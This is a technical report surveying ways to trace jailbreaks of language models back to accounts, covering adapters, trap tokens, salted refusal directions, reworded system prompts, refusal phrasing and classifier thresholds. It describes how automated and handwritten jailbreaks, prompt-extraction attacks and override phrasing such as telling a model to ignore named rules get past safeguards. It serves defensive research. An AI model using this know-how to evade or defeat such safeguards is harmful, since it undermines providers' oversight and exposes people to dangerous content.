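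Shumailov and colleagues' method requires training a model for each key, and training gets harder as the keys differ more. They suggest a separate key for each bank that buys security cameras. They consider a key for every cheap camera impractical, so for the mass market they suggest perhaps several dozen families of devices, with one key per family. An investigator could then learn which family the attacker's camera belonged to, but not who bought it.

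Recent work on marking copies, such as *DeepTracer* (2025) and *RandMark* (2026), has mostly aimed to help owners recognise stolen image models rather than to trace attacks. RandMark embeds a user-specific message in the model, which the owner recovers by running a chosen set of pictures through the suspect copy. This requires access to that copy, whereas an investigator tracing an attack may have only the altered picture. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack-tracing experiments with hundreds of copies.

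### What carries over to language models

In the vision experiments, the attacker practises on their own copy of the classifier to attack another buyer's, so giving buyers copies that don't share weak points protects the victim directly. A jailbreak, however, does harm on any account where it works, including the attacker's own. Varying the safeguards might stop it from working on other accounts, but wouldn't prevent that first use.

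The mark in an altered picture also depends on how the attacker searches. Because the changes must be too small for a person to notice, the search follows the easiest route to a wrong label, and a seller can make that route run through the tracer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 10,000 probes for one picture, and they consider a million feasible. Someone writing a jailbreak by hand sends far fewer messages and has no reason to keep the changes small. They may tell a long story or switch to another language, and nothing steers them towards the sentence or threshold that is specific to their account. In tests by Shumailov and colleagues, the pictures that worked on other copies usually had larger changes, which suggests that an attack depends less on one copy when the attacker is free to change a lot.

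Automated attacks on language models are a closer match, since many of them try one string after another and keep whatever brings the model nearer to complying. The trap strings of the Snare defence exploit that kind of search. For handwritten jailbreaks, the failure of the random tracers is more relevant. Giving each account a differently worded system prompt leaves no trace in a jailbreak unless attackers have some reason to work around the differences in wording.

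The scoring rule of Hu and colleagues has no direct counterpart for jailbreaks either, because it compares the altered picture with the original. A jailbreak usually has no original, only a harmful request surrounded by a lot of invented text. Masks are also hard to apply to text. A classifier can often still recognise a truck with half its pixels missing, but removing half the words from a request may change its meaning.

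The tracer is a better candidate because it sits beside a shared classifier and leaves the main model unchanged. A provider could attach a small tracer to the classifier that screens requests, with different connections for each group of accounts, and read the tracer's internal scores when an exploit surfaces. Those scores contain more information than a count of successes and failures, which let Fang and colleagues trace pictures that fooled several copies. A classifier also usually gives the same text the same score every time, so the provider would not have to replay the exploit dozens of times to average out the randomness of a language model's answers.

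Zhang and colleagues expected their shuffled scores to work on text as well, since the method changes only a classifier's outputs. But a safety classifier may have only two labels, harmful and harmless. With K labels, the method allows at most K(K − 1) copies, so two labels would allow only two. A classifier that sorted requests into 20 kinds of harm would allow up to 380, but the published accuracy tests used only ten copies, and a large provider has millions of accounts. If ten variants were spread evenly over a million accounts, a trace that identified the right variant every time would still leave 100,000 suspects.

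## Changing the language model itself from account to account

The image tracer worked because each buyer's copy contained a small trained part that attacks tended to disturb. The closest equivalent for a language model is a small change to its weights. A provider would train a small add-on for each variant and leave the underlying model unchanged.

### Small add-ons to one shared model

The usual add-on is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

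W′ = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), A and B together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Engineers call the pair an adapter, and a server can switch between accounts' variants by switching adapters.

An exploit tuned token by token depends on exactly how the model reacts to each token. An adapter shifts those reactions slightly, which may break the exploit while hardly affecting ordinary answers. A jailbreak written as a plausible story depends less on such details, so an adapter would probably affect it less. Whoever trains the adapter can also choose the shift, for example so that attacks developed against one variant tend to contain particular tokens.

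### What it costs to run many adapters

The simplest drawback is the storage needed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total for N adapters of size S_a and a shared model of size S_b as N × S_a + S_b. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, estimate about 2 gigabytes per adapter for a model with 200 billion parameters, or a terabyte for 500 adapters. At that size, a million accounts with an adapter each would need 2,000 terabytes, and the servers would have to fetch the right adapter for each request.

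Computing time also rises when the requests that a graphics processor handles together in a batch need different adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 256 requests in the batch, going from 8 adapters to 128 raised the time per generated token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 35.7 to 80.0 on one with 7 billion. Much of the extra time went to scheduling work for empty slots. Sizing the work to the requests using each adapter raised throughput at 128 adapters 2.3 to 2.4 times.

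Dropping the adapter partway through an answer and finishing on the shared model saved more, but slightly reduced accuracy. This is less attractive for tracing, because every account would use the same weights after the switch and so would share any weakness that shows up late in an answer.

The provider also loses some of the benefit of caching. A server normally processes a long system prompt once, stores the intermediate results and reuses them for every request that starts with the same text. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), the serving program vLLM stores these results separately for each adapter by default, so every variant needs its own copy. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) measured the copy for an 8,192-token prompt at 940 megabytes, on a model with only 1.7 billion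 parameters.

Rajput then let the adapters reuse the results that the shared model had computed without them. The first word of an answer arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the one-time shared computation, which took 417. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, but with a second training run of the same adapter it fell by only 0.8 points, which could have been chance. Activated LoRA avoids the mismatch between the adapter and the reused results because its adapters switch on only after a marker in the prompt. With both methods, the adapter doesn't affect how the model processes the system prompt, and nobody has measured how that affects a variant's weak points.

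Jaiswal and colleagues studied an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in production. The five most popular adapters received over 70% of the requests for one widely used model, so the company could give them dedicated servers. If accounts were spread evenly over the variants, no variant would be that popular. A few dozen variants, each shared by many accounts, would be much easier to run. A large provider could give each variant its own group of servers and merge the adapter permanently into the model's weights there, which removes the extra computing time.

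### Trap tokens

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter to make automated attacks leave a mark, much as the Snare defence does. The attacks it considers add a suffix, perhaps 20 tokens long, to a harmful question and keep swapping the suffix's tokens to lower the loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to begin a compliant answer.

Du and colleagues chose 100 tokens as traps. They wanted tokens that rarely occur in ordinary writing but that an automated search can still find. For example, two of their three models have separate tokens for "String" with and without a space before it, and the one without the space is much rarer in prose.

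They then trained an adapter to make these tokens attractive to the attacker. For a harmful question Q, they took a random suffix S and made a second version, S′, by putting trap tokens into it. The main training term is

L₁ = max(0, loss(Q + S′) − loss(Q + S) + 0.42)

This term reaches zero only when the version with trap tokens has a loss at least 0.42 lower than the random version. An attacker who tries a trap token will therefore seem to be making progress. A second term raises the loss of trap suffixes overall, so that the attacker's search ends in a shallow local minimum that usually doesn't produce a harmful answer.

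A third term changes the gradient, which some attacks use to choose the next token to try, so that trap tokens rank first. The fourth trains the model to respond to a trap suffix with something harmless that isn't a refusal, because some automated attacks stop as soon as the usual refusal phrases disappear from the answer. With this defence, when the AutoDAN attack stopped because it detected no refusal, the answer was harmless every time on two models and 96% of the time on the third. The training also includes ordinary instructions and answers, which are meant to keep the model useful.

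As in Snare, the traceability score of a prompt P is its share of trap tokens:

Φ(P) = number of trap tokens in P ÷ number of tokens in P

A prompt of 40 tokens with two trap tokens scores 0.05. Du and colleagues call a prompt traceable if its score is above a threshold, which they set at 0, so a single trap token is enough.

### How many of the jailbreaks it traced

The tests covered three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-13B), five attack methods and 100 harmful questions, for a total of 1,500 attempts. GPT-4o judged the answers. Against the defended models, 124 attempts produced a real jailbreak, and 109 of the resulting answers contained a trap token.

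| Attack | How it searches | Jailbreaks | Traced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | aims for suffixes that work on many models | 91 | 91 | 100% |
| AutoDAN | genetic algorithm | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| JSAA | random changes | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| GCG | gradient | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Probe | gradient, with a small model screening candidates | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All five | | 124 | 109 | 87.9% |

The overall rate of 87.9% depends largely on the Transfer attack. Tracing worked in 18 of 33 cases (55%) for the other four attacks combined. The 91 Transfer successes may not be independent, because Du and colleagues tuned that attack on 50 questions at a time, so a few suffixes could account for many of these successes.

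Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful and the prompt is not traceable, so a traced jailbreak counts as defended. On this measure, the Transfer attack has a success rate of zero on all three models, although it obtained 91 harmful answers in 300 attempts. When every jailbreak is counted, including traced ones, the attacks succeeded 8% of the time, down from 53% without the defence. That is a large improvement, but three rival defences in the same comparison (GuardReasoner, WildGuard and SelfDefend) let fewer jailbreaks through.

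The abstract also gives an average success rate "below 0.01%", but the average in the results table is 0.01. The table uses fractions (0.28 means 28%), so its average is about 1%, a hundred times the abstract's figure.

Because the threshold is 0, it matters how often ordinary text contains a trap token. Du and colleagues took the 80th percentile of the scores of texts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and got 0 for all three models. For Vicuna, the 90th percentile was 0.01, so at least one ordinary text in ten would count as traceable. The 90th percentile was 0 for the other two models, but Du and colleagues report no higher percentile, so these figures would not reveal a false-match rate of 5%. Programming code might produce more false matches, since words like "String" often come straight after a bracket there. A match is stronger evidence when false matches are rarer.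 If 55% of real attacks on the defended model contain a trap token, finding one multiplies the odds that the exploit came from that model by 5.5 when a tenth of innocent texts also contain one, and by 550 when one in a thousand does.

Du and colleagues also used GCG on Qwen, with 25 questions, to test an attacker who knows some of the trap tokens and avoids them. When the attacker avoided a fifth of the trap tokens, 64% of the finished suffixes still contained at least one of the others. This fell to 25% when the attacker avoided four-fifths, and to zero when the attacker avoided all of them, which left the provider no mark to trace. No attack counted as successful at any level of avoidance in this small test, whereas GCG had beaten the undefended model on 28 of 100 questions.

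The effect on ordinary use was uneven. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.2% for Qwen, from 64.7% to 64.0% for LLaMA and from 54.6% to 50.4% for Vicuna. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, some scores rose and others fell. Vicuna's rose from 8.8% to 26.2%, but a starting score that far below guessing suggests a fault in the scoring. These benchmarks don't measure false refusals.

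Two features of the tests limit how far the results apply to hosted models. The harmful questions for training and testing came from the same collection, JailbreakBench, so results on unfamiliar questions may be worse. The attackers could also read the loss, or at least the probabilities of the model's next tokens, while someone with an ordinary chat account usually sees only the answer. That person might instead build a suffix on an open model and then try it on the hosted one. In the paper's transfer tests, suffixes built on undefended models carried no traceable mark. The method also does not cover jailbreaks in ordinary prose, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

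### Different traps for different accounts

All users of a TrapSuffix model face the same 100 trap tokens. As with Snare, a high score can therefore only suggest that someone built the suffix against the defended model. Du and colleagues leave identifying the source model to future work.

The missing experiment would involve training perhaps ten adapters for one model, each with its own set of trap tokens. Testers would attack every adapter with the same methods and questions. An investigator would then score each suffix, without knowing its source, against all ten sets and replay it on all ten adapters. The test would also need to include suffixes built on the undefended model, to measure how often the investigator wrongly attributes them to an adapter.

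The outcome is hard to predict from the published tests. Suffixes built on an undefended model never worked on its defended version, which is encouraging. But ten adapters trained the same way on the same questions could resemble one another more than they resemble the original model. Marking is also sensitive to the number of traps. In one series of GCG tests, 24% of suffixes contained a trap token with 100 traps, but only 12% with 50 and 4% with 400. Some adapters might therefore mark attacks much better than others.

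Chance matches would become a problem as the number of sets grows. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, no two sets of 100 traps overlap, and the attacker's tokens are otherwise random. A suffix of 20 tokens then has a 2% chance of containing a token from any given wrong set. With ten sets, the chance of a match with at least one of the nine wrong sets is 17%, and with 100 sets it is 88%. Requiring two tokens from the same set would cut the 88% to about 2%. But when the attacker avoided a fifth of the traps, the remaining ones made up only 3.8% of each suffix on average, less than one token in 20, so many genuine marks would fail the stricter test.

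### Changing how each copy refuses

Researchers at the security company Sophos wanted instead to stop a jailbreak built on one copy of an open model from working on all the others. In *Locking it down*, Vörös compares their method to salting passwords, where a website adds a different random string to each password before scrambling it, so that attackers can't reuse a table of scrambled passwords prepared in advance.

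The method relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to one direction in its internal activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Sophos retrained the model with a penalty for activations that point in this direction when the request is harmful. The ordinary training goal still rewarded refusals, so the model had to learn to refuse through different activations. The penalty applied only to layers 16 to 20, where the link between the direction and refusals was strongest.

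Vörös started with 300 working GCG jailbreaks for each of two models. After salting, 2.75% still worked on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. Ordinary retraining without the penalty, or a change of system prompt, left roughly 40 to 60% of the LLaMA jailbreaks working. Salting did not noticeably change MMLU scores.

If an exploit had an independent 2.75% chance of working on each of nine other variants, it would fail on all nine 78% of the time, and replaying it on every variant would then identify the source immediately. If the chance were 50%, it would fail on all nine only about once in 500 cases.

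Sophos measured transfer from the original model to a salted copy but did not report testing transfer between two salted copies. A password salt is random and differs for each user, but the penalty in this method pushes every copy away from the same direction without specifying where it should end up, so two copies could turn the same way and share their weak points. For tracing, a provider would have to give each variant its own target direction and measure transfer between every pair. Vörös also tested only ready-made GCG suffixes, and suggests trying larger models and other kinds of attack.

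### One model that reads a hidden signal

A provider could also use the same weights for every account and change the requests instead. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to control access for two kinds of user: experts, who may see sensitive answers, and laypeople, who may not. Before a question reaches the main model, a small model rewords it in a way that shows which kind of user sent it.

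The difference lies in the choice of words. Saha and colleagues let both versions use the 500 most common English words and split the tokens for rarer words at random into two halves, one for Alice and one for Bob. While rewording Alice's question, the small model computes a score for every possible next token, and the system changes it as follows:

new score = old score, if the token is common or in Alice's half
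new score = old score − 10, otherwise

Subtracting 10 from a token's logit makes the token about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, so the small model almost always picks a synonym from the permitted half. In one example, Alice's version of a physics question has "essential" where Bob's has "necessary". The rewording preserves the meaning fairly well. A strong model answered 88.6% of a set of exam questions correctly in Alice's wording and 88.4% in Bob's, compared with 89.2% in the original.

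Saha and colleagues then trained the main model on 12,000 examples to answer medical and legal questions phrased in Alice's wording and refuse those phrased in Bob's. These topics stood in for dangerous ones. The trained GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of Bob's questions on each of the six medical and legal test sets and answered 85% to 99% of Alice's. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less reliable and refused only 57% of Bob's questions on one of the medical sets.

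An attack test showed that the model used the signal. The attacker gave the model the first 25 words of a forbidden answer, as if the model had already written them, and asked it to continue. This worked 0.4% of the time with Bob's wording and 93.3% with Alice's.

To trace jailbreaks, the hidden wording would indicate a variant instead of a permission. This would avoid many of the drawbacks of adapters, because all accounts would share the same weights and stored system prompt. But the small model would have to reword every message, and might alter a quotation or a line of code that the user wanted left alone.

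The training would also need a new goal. Saha and colleagues taught the model to be strict with one signal and lenient with the other, but a difference in strictness is a poor way to trace an exploit to an account. A provider would need dozens of signals that all make the model equally strict but give it different weak points, and nobody appears to have trained a model that way. Rewording might even make tracing harder. The attacker's exact text never reaches the main model, so an exploit can succeed only if it survives rewording, and one that survives the rewording for its own account may well survive the rewording for others.

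## Changing the system prompt and the wording of refusals

Rewording the system prompt is the easiest way to give accounts different safeguards because it requires no training. The provider would write many prompts with the same meaning and assign one to each account or group of accounts. If someone gets the model to recite its prompt and posts the result, the text identifies the variant. A published jailbreak identifies the variant only if it works better with that wording than with the others, and there is much weaker evidence that jailbreaks are this sensitive to wording.

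### Writing many prompts with one meaning

The provider would start by listing the sentences it can reword or move without changing the instructions. The appendix of *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) contains a six-sentence safety prompt for Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Three of its sentences could change like this:

| Original sentence | Possible rewording |
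|---|---|
| You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. | You are an honest, respectful and helpful assistant. |
| Please ensure that your responses are socially unbiased and positive in nature. | Please keep your replies positive and free of social bias. |
| If you don't know the answer to a question, please don't share false information. | When you can't answer a question, please don't make something up. |

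Two wordings for each of the six sentences give 2⁶ = 64 prompts. Ten sentences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts with two wordings each and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with three. Another sentence in the Llama-2 prompt lists seven kinds of content to avoid, which can be arranged in 5,040 different orders. Combined with the 64 wordings, these orders give 322,560 prompts.

The harder part is discarding the combinations that change the model's behaviour. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reword five system prompts sentence by sentence. They kept ten rewordings of each, all within 10% of the original length and scoring at least 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. One attack succeeded on 18% of harmful requests with one of the original prompts and on 26% to 48% with its ten rewordings. A provider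 therefore has to try each prompt on real requests and can't rely on a similarity score.

Every version of the system prompt also has to be equally explicit. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. Some only named a priority, such as being careful with unclear requests. Others added concrete conditions, and the most explicit also told the model what to do when in doubt. The share of refusals rose from 14.5% with the vaguest group to 17.4% with the most explicit, but the models became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If one account's prompt has a rule for doubtful cases and another's doesn't, the two accounts differ in strictness, which is a poor mark for tracing a jailbreak.

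Testing all 1,024 combinations of wordings on 850 harmful and harmless requests, the number Gupta and Tanwisuth used for most of their models, would take 870,400 answers, and the provider would have to repeat the work for every new model. Testing the 20 wordings one at a time would take only 17,000 answers, but would miss effects that appear only when wordings are combined. A sensible compromise would be to test the wordings individually and then test a random sample of the full prompts, both for safety and for how well they serve ordinary users.

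### Keeping one prompt in memory for everyone

Separate prompts, like separate adapters, make it harder to reuse stored computation. Accounts can share stored results only up to the first difference between their prompts, so two accounts whose prompts open with different sentences can share little or nothing.

Rajput measured 940 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt on a small model. At that size, separate copies of 1,024 prompts would take about 960 gigabytes.

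The provider can avoid most of this by putting the sentences that vary at the end. Suppose there are ten, each 30 tokens long and with two wordings. All accounts then share the first 7,892 tokens. The server stores two versions of the first variable sentence, four of the second and so on up to 1,024 of the tenth, because the results for each sentence also depend on the sentences before it. These 2,046 pieces contain 61,380 tokens and take up about 7 gigabytes. The shared part brings the total to about 8 gigabytes, roughly 120 times less than separate copies would need. Larger models usually store more per token, but the ratio stays the same.

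This arrangement rules out some variations, such as reordering a list near the top of the prompt, which would break the sharing from that point on. Servers also delete stored results that nobody has used for a while, so requests from an account with a rare variant would often wait while the server reprocesses the last 300 tokens, though not the whole prompt.

### When someone extracts the prompt

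Hidden prompts leak often. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each application a set of extraction queries, repeating each query ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their prompt, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms. About 52% of the leaked prompts contained instructions not to reveal them.

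These rates don't measure how often an attacker gets the exact text, which is the figure that matters for a tracing scheme. When the researchers could contact an application's developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten answers to a query agreed in meaning and two reviewers accepted it. Most of the applications came from outside developers, and a platform may protect its own instructions better. However, in 0.8% of the leaking applications, mainly on one platform, the leaked text included internal rules for defending the underlying model against jailbreaks.

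Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, tried 44 extraction queries on 212 system prompts. The prompt leaked in 37% of the query-prompt pairs on GPT-4o and 66% on Llama-3.1-8B. These figures include leaks in which the model translated, encoded or rephrased the prompt, and some of the queries asked for a translation. Translation would remove many marks that depend on a choice between synonyms. The order of sentences or list items is more likely to survive, so a provider might prefer reordering to rewording, even though reordering affects stored prompts.

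A partial leak narrows the search, as in Clancy's canary trap. With two wordings for each of ten sentences, each sentence quoted verbatim halves the number of possible variants. Four quoted sentences leave 64 of the 1,024 variants, and all ten leave one.

A leaked system prompt identifies the variant it came from, but the person who extracted it may not have written any jailbreak. Curious users and researchers often extract prompts, so a provider that treats every leaked prompt as evidence of an attack will mostly find these people rather than attackers.

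### Prompts that providers publish themselves

Some companies publish their system prompts, which lets outsiders see what the companies tell their models to do. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024, and xAI put the prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in May 2025.

Secret variants would undermine this. A user who extracted a prompt and compared it with the published text would find undisclosed differences, and might reasonably wonder what else the company had changed. The company could publish one version and say that the wording of some sentences varies between accounts. That would be honest, but it would give attackers a reason to compare accounts. Or the company could use the published prompt for every account and vary something else, such as the notice that users see when a classifier blocks a request.

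On a programming interface, the provider has less text it can vary, because the customer usually writes the system prompt. Rewording that prompt without permission could break the customer's product. The provider could add a few sentences of its own, but customers who test their products carefully may notice if two accounts behave differently.

### How much the wording changes what gets through

An early test seemed to show that the wording of a safety prompt matters little. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt that told the model to put safety before helpfulness and gave it one harmless and one harmful example. Two of their six variations changed the harmless example, two changed the harmful one, and two used instructions reworded by ChatGPT. Across all seven versions, 1,000 jailbreak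 attempts succeeded on average 4.5% of the time on ChatGPT (standard deviation 1.8 points) and 22.5% on the weaker Vicuna-13B (standard deviation 5.8 points).

Ordinary answers varied too. On one set of 80 harmless questions, a grader preferred ChatGPT's answers to an older model's 84.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, some of which may be chance. The researchers concluded that the defence doesn't depend on its exact text. Tracing, however, depends less on the overall success rate than on whether the same jailbreaks succeed under each version, which the published averages don't show.

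Park and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks under different system prompts. Each of their five prompts described a personality, such as a friendly and outgoing one, and didn't mention safety. They tested three attack methods on seven small open models from 2023 and 2024. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one personality made the attack succeed more often than it did without one. The largest increase was from 2% to 58%, for an automated attack called LAA on Llama-2-7B. But LAA never worked on that model under any of the prompts with two other collections of harmful requests, so the increase may depend on the 50 requests in the main test.

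The rewordings give a more direct measure. These are the success rates of LAA on the larger Llama-2-13B:

| Personality in the prompt | Original wording | Ten rewordings, range | Ten rewordings, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 40–56% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 24–46% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 26–48% | 34.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 12–30% | 20.0% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 8–32% | 18.4% |

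Park and colleagues emphasise that the personalities rank in the same order whether one uses the originals or the averages. Personality accounted for about 74% of the variation among the rewordings, and the rest came from differences between texts that were supposed to mean the same thing.

Newer models may be less sensitive to rewording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested frontier models on harmful requests reworded without changing their meaning. The effects of each kind of rewording were small and mostly not statistically significant, and the significant ones usually made the model safer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers 44 languages and found that reworded harmful requests succeeded more often than the main wording on four of the models it tested, by 0.06 to 1.89 percentage points.

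Rewording can change many individual results even when the average difference is small. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the average difference was 1.89 points, but the reworded version of a request succeeded more often than the main version in 4,554 cases and less often in 2,603. Tracing needs such differences in both directions. However, both studies reworded the user's request, while a tracing scheme would reword the system prompt. Nobody appears to have published a test of how rewording only the system prompt changes which jailbreaks work on a 2026 frontier model.

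Instructions affect a capable model's judgment in close cases. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model graded other models' answers as harmful or harmless under 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers varied by 10.8 points on average, even among versions that differed only in surface wording. This is another reason to give the grader the same instructions for every variant in a replay.

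### Wording that leaves no trace

A provider wants rewordings that ordinary users never notice, but such rewordings may not affect jailbreaks either. Still, an attacker who stops at the first draft that works often ends up with a jailbreak that barely succeeds, and a small change to the system prompt affects such a jailbreak more than it affects a clearly harmless question.

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis, a model refuses when its impression of a request passes a cut-off, and impressions vary from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The cut-off moved by 0.14 standard deviations between the vaguest and the most explicit instructions. As a rough estimate, a shift of that size would raise the refusal rate for a harmless request from 1% to about 1.5%, and lower the success rate of an exploit that works half the time to about 44%. The exploit's success rate changes far more, but telling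 50% from 44% takes more than 300 replays on each variant. The estimate assumes that jailbreaks follow the same curve as the plain requests in the study.

A larger difference between prompts wouldn't necessarily help, because an attack can arrive at the same exploit under both. Park and colleagues tested this with LAA, an attack that adds a string to the request and adjusts it using the probabilities of the model's next tokens. They ran it for 50 harmful requests without a personality prompt, then again with each of five personalities in place during the search. On average, 79.6% of the strings were identical with and without the personality, ranging from 66% for conscientiousness to 88% for agreeableness.

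If attacks on two different system prompts produce the same string, nobody can trace it to one of them. Replaying the string would give the same success counts and the same ranking whichever prompt the attacker had faced, so the ranking would be wrong for at least one of them. The prompt in place when the string was used still made a large difference. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate ranged from 2% to 56% depending on the personality in the prompt, whereas building the string with that personality in place changed the rate by at most 12 points on any model. Replay would therefore tend to pick the most permissive variant even if the string came from another, and more replays can't correct this.

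These results come from one automated attack, LAA, run with its default settings on old models. The strings that differed may carry some trace of the system prompt, but the researchers did not test for one. A person who writes jailbreaks by hand may also react to the system prompt in ways that LAA does not, especially after extracting it.

A provider could give its safety rules a different name in each variant of the system prompt, such as "Harbour rules" in one and "Meadow rules" in another. The name would make no difference to ordinary users, but an attacker who had seen the prompt might tell the model to ignore the Harbour rules in a jailbreak, and the name would identify their variant. This only works against attackers who read the prompt and don't think to remove the name before posting.

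### Refusals as marks

A jailbreak's author who has not seen the system prompt still sees the refusals, which are often the only feedback on why a draft failed. A refusal can vary in its opening phrase, its length, whether it explains the decision and whether it offers an alternative. Eight opening phrases and two options for each of the other three features would give 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 styles, but probably only the opening phrase would appear in a jailbreak.

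The wording of an account's refusals could end up in a published jailbreak because some jailbreaks forbid the model to use particular words. In their 2023 test of defence prompts, Zhang and colleagues grouped this trick with wrapping a harmful request in a harmless format, and 8 of their 50 jailbreaks were in that group. If the attacker's account always refuses with "That falls outside what I can do here" and the posted jailbreak forbids exactly that sentence, the provider has a strong clue. A common phrase such as "I cannot help" would prove nothing, because lists of forbidden phrases circulate on forums.

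Many automated attacks also rely on a list of refusal phrases to decide when to stop. Park and colleagues tested a list of 18, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", on 100 answers that three people had labelled. The list agreed with the majority of the labellers on only 62 answers and counted 53% of the failed attempts as successes. If a variant's refusals avoid every phrase on the list, a search using the list may stop early with a string that doesn't work, as AutoDAN did against TrapSuffix. An attacker who notices the problem will add the account's own refusal phrase to the list. The provider would see that phrase only if the attacker published the attack's code as well as the finished string.

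Varying the phrase has little effect on users, since most of them rarely see a refusal and the meaning stays the same. It is safest when a classifier blocks the request and the product then shows a prewritten notice, because the choice of notice can't affect whether the request is blocked.

When the model writes the refusal itself, instructions about style can also change how often it refuses. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a system prompt that makes refusals more psychologically informed. With no further training, the prompt lowered average compliance with harmful requests across a set of disguised and persuasive forms from 25.4% to 19.0%. For requests backed by a logical argument, compliance fell from 59.3% to 46.2%. A provider that used this style for some accounts and a plain one for others would make the first group's safeguards stricter. It could avoid that by letting the model decide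 whether to refuse and then rewriting the refusal in a separate step, which would add a short delay.

Varying the explanation or the suggested alternatives in a refusal needs more care than varying its opening phrase. An explanation may help an honest user rephrase a question, but it may also show an attacker what to change. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, prompts that asked for safe help raised the share of answers offering a safe alternative from 2.8% to 6.8%, so users with such a prompt got this help more often than others. The difference is also hard to measure automatically. Automatic labels agreed with a human reviewer on only 72 of 105 answers from three frontier models, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. It would be simpler to give every account the same explanation and alternatives and vary only the phrasing.

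## Changing classifier thresholds and classifiers

A classifier's threshold is simpler to vary than an adapter or a system prompt, since it is one number per account. But like other differences in strictness, it is a poor way to mark an account, because an exploit reveals little about where the threshold was set. Giving accounts classifiers that are equally strict but make different mistakes is better in principle. Nobody appears to have tested either method for tracing jailbreaks.

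### How a classifier decides what to block

The most detailed published account of such a system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It describes two classifiers trained on artificial examples, which a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the request. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate rises above the threshold.

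The threshold therefore also determines how much of an answer the account receives. Suppose the estimate is 0.20 after the first paragraph, 0.55 after the second and 0.65 after the third. An account with a threshold of 0.60 receives about two paragraphs, and one with a threshold of 0.70 receives all three.

The successor system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads each answer together with the request that led to it. As with the cybersecurity checks on Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic first. It passes about 5.5% to a second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

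score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Developers usually set a classifier's threshold by deciding what share of harmless conversations it may refuse. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks still got through.

Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks and more harmless requests. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.29 refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and misses 24% of harmful ones. A threshold of 2.41 misses 6% of harmful requests but refuses 0.8% of harmless ones, 16 times as many.

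A better classifier improves both figures at once. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, while the model alone refused 14%. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying testers to try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

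| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

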